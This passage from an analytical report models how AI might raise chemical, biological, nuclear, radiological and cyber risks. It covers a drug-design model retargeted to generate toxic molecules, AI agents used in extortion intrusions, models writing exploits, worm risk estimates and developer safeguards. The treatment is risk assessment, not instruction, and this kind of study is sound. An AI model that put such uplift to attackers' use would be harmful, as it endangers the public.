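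A modern AI model might have helped with some of these problems, for example by supplying knowledge that a group lacks when its expert works in the wrong branch of biology. But contamination ruined the cult's cultures because members did not keep their equipment sterile, which takes practice as well as knowledge, and a model could not have made the leaders honest about their progress.

In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026, several people who work on biological risks cited Aum Shinrikyo when discussing the danger that AI might lower the barriers for similar groups. But a chemical caused all the deaths they had in mind. The case shows that such a group can exist and will keep trying, but it is poor evidence that one can succeed with biological weapons.

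The attacks also led several senior US public figures and political scientists to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). Both deadlines passed without such an attack. Forecasters in the 1990s did not have to consider AI, but their mistake shows the risk of inferring a trend from one exceptional group.

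### Why a list of toxic molecules is not a weapon

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, describes the best-known demonstration of AI's relevance to chemical weapons. Drug companies use models that propose new molecules and score each one, penalizing predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues made their model reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

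Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, therefore concludes only that people can easily redirect a drug-design tool towards harm. The experiment does not show that the molecules would be as toxic as predicted. Predictions are least reliable for substances unlike those in the training data, so the predicted toxicity of the most novel molecules on the list is the most doubtful.

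Brackmann and colleagues add that an attacker has little reason to invent a new molecule, because chemists already know how to make the traditional agents. One of the group, Cédric Invernizzi, also took part in Urbina's experiment, which gives their judgement some weight. They describe the result as a wake-up call, but point out that any of these molecules would still count as a chemical weapon under the Convention if someone used it as one.

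Attackers already have a good chance of success at the agent-design stage of an attack chain. If that chance is 90% because known agents exist, a perfect design tool could raise the overall chance of success by at most about 11% in relative terms (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), however many molecules it proposed. Aum Shinrikyo did not fail for lack of a sufficiently toxic molecule.

AI that plans how to make a chemical is more relevant. A 15-member OPCW expert group studied AI during 2025 and reported its findings in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group notes that people trying to make chemical weapons have historically lacked tacit knowledge, precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. It finds that software can now reduce the time and technical knowledge needed for planning, though the software does not provide precursors, equipment or supply chains.

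The group also examined remote automated laboratories, which someone could in principle combine with planning software to obtain a complex molecule without handling the ingredients or equipment. Inspectors who watch for suspicious purchases would then miss part of the activity. The group therefore considers it increasingly important for these laboratories to verify their customers' identities and record their orders.

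Automated laboratories would probably help less with a mass-casualty chemical attack than with a biological one. They mostly serve research, which usually needs only small samples. A small sample of a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic, but a mass-casualty attack with a nerve agent would need much more material. This could change if automated industrial plants became easy to hire, although a large order for toxic material would be easier to notice.

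The group worked from expert presentations and published research, so its report is an informed judgement about what AI tools might allow, not a measurement of uplift. It recommends that the OPCW keep track of companies that sell chemical planning software, encourage them to check their users, and draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities. It also suggests using similar software defensively, to identify dangerous chemicals before anyone makes them and to expand the reference data that helps detectors recognise them. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI, so it can only encourage companies to cooperate.

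### Why advice adds least to a nuclear attack

Every nuclear weapon so far has come from a state programme. In countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track fissile material and visit the facilities that produce it. A terrorist group has no such facilities and would have to steal or buy the material. Aum Shinrikyo had money and contacts in the former Soviet Union at an unusually chaotic time, but *The Aum Shinrikyo Report* describes its inquiries about nuclear weapons as unsuccessful.

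If a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material and, once it has the material, a 20% chance of building and using a weapon, its overall chance is 1 in 500,000. A perfect adviser that raised the 20% to 100% would multiply the overall chance by five, but only to 1 in 100,000. In the invented biological chain, good laboratory coaching also multiplied the overall chance by five, but from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Under a threshold based on ratios alone, the two models would count as equally worrying.

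The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever the material is much harder to get than the expertise. It would no longer hold if AI made the material easier to get. That is harder to imagine than AI helping with design, because the main obstacles to getting the material are guards, inspectors and the cost of industrial plants.

A government that already has enrichment plants or reactors may lack experienced weapons engineers, and AI that did some of their work could shorten its weapons programme. However, a government can train its own specialists and run an open-weight model without the developer seeing how it is used, so safeguards on a commercial chatbot would do little to stop it. A threat model for a state's nuclear programme should therefore estimate how much time AI would save, whereas one for terrorists should focus on access to nuclear material. The time a programme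 takes also affects whether other countries can detect it.

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a radiological device, or "dirty bomb", does not need fissile material. Suitable material is easier to obtain because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, and the main barriers are licensing and physical security. As with a chemical, the harm depends on how much escapes and how many people it reaches, though evacuation and cleanup could cost far more than the direct injuries. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scavengers accidentally opened an abandoned radiotherapy source, killing four people and contaminating about 250. Information adds little to this threat because getting a source is harder than understanding what it does.

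### How AI developers treat nuclear risk

AI developers no longer agree on whether to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for nuclear or radiological ones. The 2025 versions used the label CBRN, and in March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A complete rewrite in February 2026 introduced the current structure.

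OpenAI made a similar distinction in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities closely but lists nuclear and radiological ones for further research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, kept a single CBRN category.

Anthropic does not explain the change in its policy, but the wording of the thresholds suggests a reason. The lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The higher one covers novel weapons and applies when a model can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is "currently the primary barrier". Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading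 specialists. Neither threshold suits nuclear weapons, because even a team with the right specialist would need fissile material.

The higher threshold also shows that chemical and biological weapons don't fit well in one category. Anthropic limits it to weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A new pathogen might cause that much harm, but a chemical attack would require enormous quantities of the agent and a huge delivery operation. In practice, the threshold therefore mostly concerns biological weapons, although its title mentions both.

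Secrecy is another plausible reason. The US government classifies information about nuclear weapon design, so a company cannot easily write or publish a realistic test. Anthropic has instead worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile and began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had jointly developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Anthropic therefore has a safeguard against nuclear misuse but no threshold for it.

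This arrangement suits the terrorist case, where a model adds little and a filter is an easy precaution. It covers states less well. In its threshold for automated research, Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. But a model meets that threshold only if it can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model that saved a government two years of nuclear engineering might not meet any threshold in the policy.

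### What carries over from a biological template

The chain of stages in a biological threat model is the easiest part to reuse for other weapons. For all four kinds of weapon, an analyst can divide an attack into planning, acquisition, production, delivery and avoiding detection, and estimate a particular attacker's chance of success at each stage. The bottleneck and the calculation of harm take more work to adapt.

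| Part of the biological template | Chemical | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages with a chance of success at each | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Hands-on skill as the main bottleneck | Partly; quantity and precursors matter as much or more | No; fissile material | No; access to a radioactive source |
| Novices as the typical attacker | Only for small attacks | No; states | Partly |
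| Harm that spreads between people | No; depends on quantity and exposure | No; mostly one explosion | No; contamination and clean-up |
| AI coaching as the main source of uplift | Partly; mostly planning and small-scale production | Little for terrorists, possibly more for states | Little |

A threat model for anthrax and other biological agents that do not spread between people would also need to include some of the obstacles to using chemical weapons, such as producing enough of the agent and delivering it. Aum Shinrikyo struggled with both when it tried to use anthrax, so better laboratory technique alone would not have been enough.

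A chemical threat model could start as a copy of the biological one, with contagion removed and a separate stage added for production in quantity. In a nuclear model for terrorists, one stage would matter so much that the others would hardly affect the result. A nuclear model for states would have to measure time saved instead of the chance of success. A developer that used the biological template unchanged for all four threats would probably overestimate how much a chatbot could help a terrorist with a nuclear weapon, and might overlook what a more capable model could do for a government.

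## Whether cyber harm comes from many small attacks or a few large ones

Cybercrime leaves far more records than attacks with physical weapons do, but those records are a poor guide if most of the expected harm comes from rare attacks. Criminals defraud people online every day, while a worm that wrecks computers around the world may appear once in a decade. If such worms account for most of the expected harm, analysts have to guess, much as they do for pathogens.

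### How small losses add up

Suppose a criminal spends $2,000 sending a million fraudulent messages, and one recipient in 100,000 loses $5,000. Ten people lose a total of $50,000. The other 999,990 messages fail, but they cost almost nothing to send. The next day the criminal can reuse the same text and software, and a program can pick a million new targets from a list or scan the internet for machines with a known weakness.

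Criminals reuse the same ransomware in many attacks. Victims reported 3,611 ransomware attacks to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Ten variants accounted for 56.8% of them, an average of about 200 attacks each.

Some common crimes take a lot of labour. The FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run cryptocurrency investment scams using trafficked people as forced labour. The scammers win a victim's trust over a long period, then show fake profits to encourage larger payments. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion this way in 2025. The number of victims depends mainly on how many conversations the workers can keep going, so a chatbot that could hold those conversations would remove that limit.

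The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up from 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in 2024.

| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
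| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $0.22 billion | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $0.03 billion | $9,000 |
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

Fraud accounts for 85% of the reported losses. The categories that the FBI calls cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, other malware, networks of hijacked computers and the theft of phone numbers) account for about 2.5%. Most of the recorded harm therefore comes from deceiving people rather than breaking into computers. Anterola and colleagues' ten types of attack include business email fraud but not investment fraud, the largest category in the FBI's figures.

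A loss that is small nationally can also be large for the victim. Investment fraud makes up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses, and a loss of $118,500 may be someone's life savings. But no single case is large enough to noticeably affect the national total, so the total changes fairly smoothly and analysts can learn from it.

### Estimating the worldwide total

The FBI counts only what victims report to it, mostly in the United States. The most careful worldwide figure comes from *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a March 2026 technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. GovAI reviewed 27 existing estimates, ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and then built its own from three sources.

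GovAI estimated the worldwide cost of cyber harm at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues used these figures as their baseline. About $200 billion of the total is direct losses to individuals, scaled up from an American academic survey. Another $200 billion is businesses' losses and the cost of responding to attacks, scaled up from a British government survey. The remaining $100 billion or so is spending on defence. GovAI left out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and harm to national security because these are hard to measure. The report received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

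Some estimates are much larger. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, reports a forecast of $10.5 trillion for 2025 by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. A forum post, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, points out that even $8 trillion would mean about $1,000 for every person on Earth. It makes a rough estimate by multiplying the FBI's total by four, because the United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, and then by two to account for unreported crime. Applied to the FBI's 2025 total, this method gives about $167 billion.

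GovAI's figure excluding defence spending is $400 billion, more than twice as much. Part of the difference is the cost of responding to attacks, which the FBI's figures mostly leave out. The rest depends largely on how much crime goes unreported.

The $500 billion is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A survey of last year's victims can capture the cost of a global worm only if there was one last year, and even then the sample might miss a few badly hit companies. The defence spending can't be attributed to only small attacks or only large ones, because a company's security team protects it against both common criminals and worms.

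### Why AI's share is hard to see

Under-reporting varies by crime. The FBI calls its figure for ransomware losses "artificially low" because it normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with repairs, and because some victims report no loss at all. A factory that stopped work for two weeks and refused to pay the ransom could appear in the data as having lost nothing.

Many more people report cybercrime in surveys than in complaints to police. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* surveyed 11,840 adults and estimated that 2.8 million Australians, 14% of adults, had been victims within a year. The FBI received about a million complaints in 2025, though the United States has more than ten times as many people as Australia. The comparison is loose because the years and definitions of crime differ,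 and many of the Australian incidents were probably minor.

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count complaints involving AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses. These figures don't measure how much harm AI added, because criminals might have defrauded some of these people without it, and other victims may never learn that a voice or profile was fake.

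Comparing totals from year to year doesn't help much either. Reported losses rose by 64% in 2021, 49% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, so nobody could have picked out a 20% increase from AI in any one of those years. A 20% rise was easy to see in the invented online fraud discussed earlier, but that example relied on victims reporting a steady share of crimes and on nothing else changing, and neither condition holds in real data.

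If cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage, a 20% increase would add $100 billion, about the level of damage at which some companies say they would add safeguards. GovAI notes that AI could cause this much harm just by making existing crimes more efficient, and concludes that the data are too incomplete for anyone to detect such an increase directly. Company policies mostly concern single large events, so harm on that scale could build up without triggering any of them.

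### Two worms and what they cost

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. In the GovAI report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) think the two worms may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

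WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, locked the files on about 230,000 computers in seven hours. The worm checked for a web address that did not exist. A security researcher registered the address, which turned out to stop most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti put the cost at $1 billion to $4 billion.

NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread further than intended. It reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in the company's Ukrainian operation and nearly wiped all of Maersk's data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

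Estimates of NotPetya's cost vary widely. The only academic study with a published method added the $1.8 billion that eight companies reported losing to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down their supply chains. It may have overstated losses by counting sales that went to competitors, but it also left out Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Adjusting for Ukraine gives about $17 billion. A cruder method, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion.

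Both attacks could have been much worse. Before the researcher intervened, WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours, so eight more hours at that rate would have meant 24 million infected computers and $210 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti think these figures are too high, because owners would have disconnected their machines and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Their rough upper limit for the damage from a worm today is $150 billion.

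That limit draws on scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, in which a malicious email spreads from company to company and locks computers. In the mildest version, it hits 250,000 companies and about 30 million computers and causes $85 billion in losses. Ransom payments account for only about $1 billion of that, while lost output and consumption account for $50 billion, not counting knock-on losses at other firms. The most severe version costs $193 billion. The FBI's ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, which is the largest cost in these scenarios.

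Lloyd's described the scenarios as unlikely but plausible. Halstead and Righetti could not tell how Lloyd's had arrived at some of the inputs, such as the length of the disruption, so the scenarios are better evidence of the possible scale than of the exact cost.

### What stops most attackers from releasing a worm

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Halstead and Righetti argue that the bottleneck for a destructive worm is what they call an "elite exploit". Such an exploit works remotely, gives the attacker a high degree of control, needs no action by the victim and affects software on more than 10 million systems. They think everything else involved in making a worm is much easier.

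The 2017 leak is their best evidence. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009 in the dataset they use, and both came soon after attackers got elite exploits that someone else had developed. The worms of the early 2000s also suggest that attackers' ability is the main limit. The same dataset contains 13 major worms from 1999 to 2004, and individual hackers probably made most of them. Better email filters and automatic software updates then made such attacks much harder. Worms are therefore rare because of these defences, and could become common again if AI helped attackers get past them.

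Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk from three parts: capability, willingness and damages. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a destructive worm within a year by the chance that at least one would be willing to. This gives a probability p for each class, and the classes combine as follows:

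P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Expected damage is the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states have a 5% chance of releasing a worm this year, criminal groups have a 2% chance and nobody else can do it. The chance of an attack is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. If AI gave individual hackers a 10% chance, the total would rise to 16.2%. If each worm caused $30 billion in damage, expected damage would rise from about $2.1 billion to $4.9 billion a year.

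The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators. Awkwardly, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge, the number of attackers in a class affects the result only through willingness, so anyone estimating willingness has to allow for tens of thousands of professional hackers in one class and about five states in another.

### The pilot survey

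Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to collect estimates from other people. They described a hypothetical study in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They asked respondents to assume by default that the model had open weights and no safeguards. Thirteen superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and eight cybersecurity experts answered in mid-2025.

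| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

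The chance of a very costly worm roughly tripled in both groups, and expected damage rose by a factor of two to five. Halstead and Righetti's three-part model gives a smaller increase, about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They trust the respondents' totals least because, even without AI progress, those totals are about ten times what the past record implies.

The expected damage implied by the respondents' answers also depends heavily on very unlikely events. The median expert gave a 20% chance that worms would cause between $100 million and $1 billion of total damage in 2026 without further AI progress, and a 0.095% chance that they would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The first range adds at most $0.2 billion to expected damage (20% of $1 billion), while the second adds at least $0.95 billion (0.095% of $1 trillion), although it is about 200 times less likely. No expert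 can reliably tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 5,000, so the total expected damage is about as uncertain as an estimate for a pandemic.

The sample was small, and Halstead and Righetti recruited experts according to who was available. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report. Only four took part in a second round, which covered just capability and willingness. Respondents could not discuss their answers, and nobody will be able to score most of the forecasts because they depend on a hypothetical result. Respondents had also read a 16-page summary that made the case for worrying about worms, which may have influenced them even though it left out Halstead and Righetti's own numbers.

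The survey also predates Anthropic's Mythos models. Respondents expected AI to reach the hypothetical capability around 2030, an estimate Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of known Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos did so 181 times. Expert teams with large computing budgets produced the exploits Anthropic has described, and none of these exploits meets all four conditions for an elite exploit. Still, Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the bar.

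### How the two parts compare

The WannaCry and NotPetya worms together cost about $11 billion. Spread over 2009 to 2025, that is less than $1 billion a year, compared with about $400 billion a year in losses and response costs from all cybercrime. Even if each worm cost $150 billion, the upper limit, it would take nearly three a year to match that total. So far, cyber harm has come overwhelmingly from many separate attacks, and no reasonable correction to the worm estimates would change that.

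It is less clear how much of the harm that AI might add would come from worms. Anterola and colleagues estimated the added harm from a public model at $67.9 billion, or about $136 billion with the doubling they apply to open weights. In the pilot survey, median expected worm damage rose by $23 billion among superforecasters and $52 billion among experts. Worms could make up a substantial minority of AI's contribution if the survey is right, but would make up a few percent if the three-part model is right.

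The disagreement is about how often unskilled attackers would succeed if they tried elite methods with AI's help. Anterola and colleagues assume they will mostly fail, so the four rarest types of attack in their table add only about $0.25 billion. Halstead and Righetti calculate what would happen if many of them succeeded. Both calculations can be right given their assumptions, and which assumption is more realistic depends on how good models become at developing exploits.

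### Defensive AI and faster patching

Software companies can also use AI to find and fix flaws in new software before they release it. Halstead and Righetti think defenders would start to benefit from such checks after roughly 6 to 12 months, as tested software replaces old software.

They expect the danger to be greatest in the first three months after a capable model's release. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits and patches, but it does less to get people to install the patches. In one test that Anthropic reported, Mythos produced the first demonstration exploit for a newly disclosed Windows flaw within 31 minutes of the patch's release. When attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners took 10 days to patch 80% of the servers and 23 days to patch more than 92%. At that pace, a flaw affecting 400 million computers would still leave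 nearly 32 million exposed after 23 days, about as many as the worm infects in the mildest Lloyd's scenario.

Faster patching would have reduced the damage in 2017, since patches for the flaw behind both worms had been available for a month or two. But it does almost nothing to protect a victim who willingly sends money to a fake investment company. Defences against fraud have to recognise suspicious messages and payments. Because criminals send so many messages, small improvements in filtering matter. A filter that catches 99.9% of fraudulent emails lets through half as many as one that catches 99.8%.

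Defensive tools also need people to run them properly. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* warns that poorly implemented AI defences can create new problems, such as wrong settings and over-reliance on automation. GovAI thinks AI's net effect on cybercrime could be positive, but says nobody yet knows how well the benefits will reach poorly funded government agencies, critical infrastructure and organisations in developing countries.

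Halstead and Righetti's respondents also considered giving vetted defenders a four-month head start with a powerful model before anyone could download it. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and others argued that the later release would undo much of the benefit.

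### Data that would settle the shares

For common crime, the most useful data would come from repeating the same victim survey every year in many countries, with fixed definitions. GovAI had to scale British and American results up to the whole world, which probably explains much of the width of its interval. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) is a step toward such a survey because it compares its sample with the previous year's and examines unreported crime. A survey that also recorded lost business would show how much of the total comes from the largest incidents.

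Showing AI's contribution requires more direct evidence. GovAI suggests looking for AI-written code in malware, watching criminals' discussions of AI tools, and tracking changes in the labour that fraud operations use. If scam centres employed fewer people while their victims' losses kept rising, that would be a strong sign that chatbots had taken over some of the work.

For worms, researchers could run the study that Halstead and Righetti only imagined, in which moderately skilled hackers have an AI system and three months to develop an elite exploit in a controlled setting. A success rate near zero would support Anterola and colleagues' low estimate, and a rate near 25% would support the higher one.

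Experience will also help, though slowly. The chance of a major worm has been about 13% a year, which gives about a 50% chance of five years without one. If AI tripled the yearly chance, that would fall to about 8%, so five years without a major worm would be moderate evidence against a tripling.

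## Attackers who want money and attackers who want mass casualties

Any estimate of how AI will change the number of attacks is partly a guess about what people will decide to do. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would add 20% to phishing attempts, and Halstead and Righetti had to estimate how many hackers would be willing to release a worm. These decisions depend heavily on motive. Criminals who want money attack when they expect a profit, so cheaper attacks bring more attacks. The number of attempts to cause mass casualties depends instead on how many people want to kill on that scale and have the means to try.

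### When a crime starts to pay

Suppose an attempt to extort money from a small business costs a criminal $100 in time and tools and has a 1% chance of bringing in $5,000. The expected return is $50, so the criminal loses $50 per attempt on average and has no reason to try. If AI does most of the work and the cost falls to $20, each attempt earns $30 on average, which gives the criminal a reason to make thousands.

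An attempt pays when its cost c is less than the chance of success p times the gain g:

c < p × g

AI can lower the cost of an attempt or raise its chance of success. In the example, the attempt becomes profitable on average if the cost drops below $50, or if the cost stays at $100 and the chance of success rises above 2%.

The number of attempts can jump because many similar targets become profitable at about the same time. Suppose an attempt returns an average of $500 from each of 1,000 large firms, $150 from each of 10,000 medium-sized firms, $50 from each of 100,000 small businesses and $10 from each of a million households. Suppose also that criminals make one attempt a year on every profitable target.

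| Cost of an attempt | Targets that pay | Attempts a year | Victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Large and medium-sized firms | 11,000 | $2 million |
| $60 | Large and medium-sized firms | 11,000 | $2 million |
| $20 | Small businesses as well | 111,000 | $7 million |
| $5 | Households as well | 1,111,000 | $17 million |

Cutting the cost from $100 to $60 changes nothing, but cutting it further to $20 multiplies the number of attempts by ten. Losses rise only three and a half times, because the new victims have less to lose. Real criminals and targets vary more than this, so attempts would rise less abruptly. But an analyst who saw that the first cut changed nothing could still badly underestimate the effect of the second.

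Some of a criminal's costs, such as the risk of prison, have little to do with AI. If each attempt carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a prison sentence that the criminal would pay $40,000 to avoid, that adds $40 to the cost of every attempt. An attempt that cost $20 now costs $60 and is no longer profitable. A safeguard can have the same effect without stopping every criminal from using a model, if it makes the model's help slow or unreliable enough to push the cost back above the $50 break-even point.

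### Evidence from extortion cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the same economics. Anthropic argues that AI reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were once barely worth attacking become worthwhile.

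Several cases in the report involve people whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One ran an automated system that searched 1.8 million phone apps for access credentials. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A separate Russian-speaking criminal, who had wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data, later attacked about thirty AI companies with small variations on one method. Some attackers also ran their AI agents on stolen accounts, so their victims paid for the computing.

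These cases are good evidence that one person can now handle dozens of victims. They are weaker evidence that criminals have moved on to poorer targets, since the victims include an airline, an energy company and several software providers. Anthropic gives no figures for what the attacks cost, and it chose the cases because they were notable and new. The cases don't show how many attempts criminals made in total, or how many they would have made without AI.

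Attackers also need skill, but they seem to need less of it than before. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They differ instead in orchestration, meaning how well they coordinate AI systems and tools across an operation. The number of banned accounts can't show whether cybercrime is growing, because it also depends on how hard Anthropic looks for misuse.

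Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* calls modern AI systems "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things" and argues that defenders will need AI as well. Such an adviser would presumably help a terrorist as readily as a thief, but it is harder to say whether it would lead to more terrorism.

### The few who are both willing and able

Suppose 100 people in a country would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and 1% of them have the ability, which makes one potential attacker. If AI raises that share to 10%, there are ten, even though nobody has become more hostile and the price of an attempt may not have changed.

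An analyst should not count this help twice. If all 100 people try, the number of attempts stays at 100 and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%. If only the able ones try, AI raises the number of attempts from one to ten, and nearly all of them succeed. Either way, expected successes rise from one to ten. A model that multiplied both the number of attempts and the chance of success by ten would wrongly predict a hundredfold increase.

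Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could let people cause mass destruction without the rare expertise it now requires. In a passage from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) quoted by Transformer, he warns that a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Amodei worries that there may be many such people, and that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually do it. He also thinks people who already have the expertise might become able to cause even more destruction, which would make attacks more severe rather than increase the number of attackers.

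The argument is strongest if expertise and the wish to kill rarely occur in the same person. Suppose that in a country of 10 million adults, 100 are willing to kill and 1 in 100 adults has the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, about one willing person is also skilled. If skilled people are ten times less likely to be willing, the expected number falls to 0.1, so the country probably has no one with both traits. A tool that gave everyone the skill would raise the number of potential attackers to 100 in both cases, which is a hundredfold increase in the first case and a thousandfold increase in the second.

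Simple arithmetic also supports Amodei's claim that somebody would do it "sooner or later". If each willing and able person has a 1% chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one acts that year is 1% with one such person, about 10% with ten and 63% with 100.

Amodei's argument is about what a very capable AI would make possible, so it could be right about the future even if it is wrong about today's chatbots. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its present rate, which he says is not certain. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which mid-2025 models barely helped novices to finish, is therefore evidence about how far AI was from that level in 2025.

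### Why terrorism is rare

Critics doubt that many people want to cause mass casualties and lack only the ability. David Manheim, quoted by Transformer, says that anyone thinking about terrorism should first ask "why there is so little of it", and answers that most people don't want to do it and are busy with other things. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says that most biologists have no wish to use the skills that a biological attack would require.

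The record supports them so far. The anthrax letters of 2001 are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, even though the country now has many more trained biologists. The mass-casualty attacks that experts forecast in the 1990s did not happen. Aum Shinrikyo's known victims were all harmed by chemicals.

But the record mostly concerns people with training, and Amodei's argument is about people without it. Very roughly 200,000 Americans have earned biology doctorates since the anthrax letters, at nearly 10,000 a year, and none of them has carried out a deadlier biological attack in the United States. When none of n people has done something, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in n (the upper end of a 95% interval), which here is 3 in 200,000. If 100 million people had the same ability and the same rate applied, there could be up to 1,500 attackers.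 The calculation is crude, since many of these biologists lack the relevant skills and some attempts may have failed unnoticed. Still, the good behaviour of a small group of experts is weak evidence that it would be safe to extend their abilities to a much larger group.

The other reply is that people who do want to kill prefer simple, reliable weapons. Transformer points out that the typical American mass shooter is a lone man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he could.

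Suppose an attacker's familiar weapon works half the time and a pathogen works once in 1,000 attempts. If AI raises the pathogen's chance to one in 100, it still fails 99% of the time. An attacker who wants the best chance of killing someone will stay with the familiar weapon, so AI's help will not add a biological attack. An attacker who cares only about the largest possible death toll might accept the odds. Terrorists may therefore have a threshold, as criminals do, but theirs depends on how well the alternatives work rather than on money. Below the threshold, a tenfold increase in the number of people able to carry out a biological attack does not produce a tenfold increase in attacks.

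Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, accepts much of this in *On the Adolescence of Technology*. He summarises the counterargument as "People Don't Do Things" and agrees that those who seriously try are rare and usually bad at it. He also thinks that making misuse difficult and annoying mostly works for now, because few would-be attackers persist. But he objects that damage from such attacks follows a power law, in which a few events cause most of the harm, so the first competent attempt could be catastrophic, and that people worry less with each quiet year before it.

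The two sides therefore disagree more about what to do than about the facts. Both expect very few serious attempts. Critics find that reassuring, while Amodei and Mowshowitz answer that one success could be enough. Evidence could resolve their disagreement about why people willing to use such weapons don't use them now. AI will matter a great deal if the difficulty deters them, but much less if they simply prefer guns and bombs.

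### What Boko Haram used AI for

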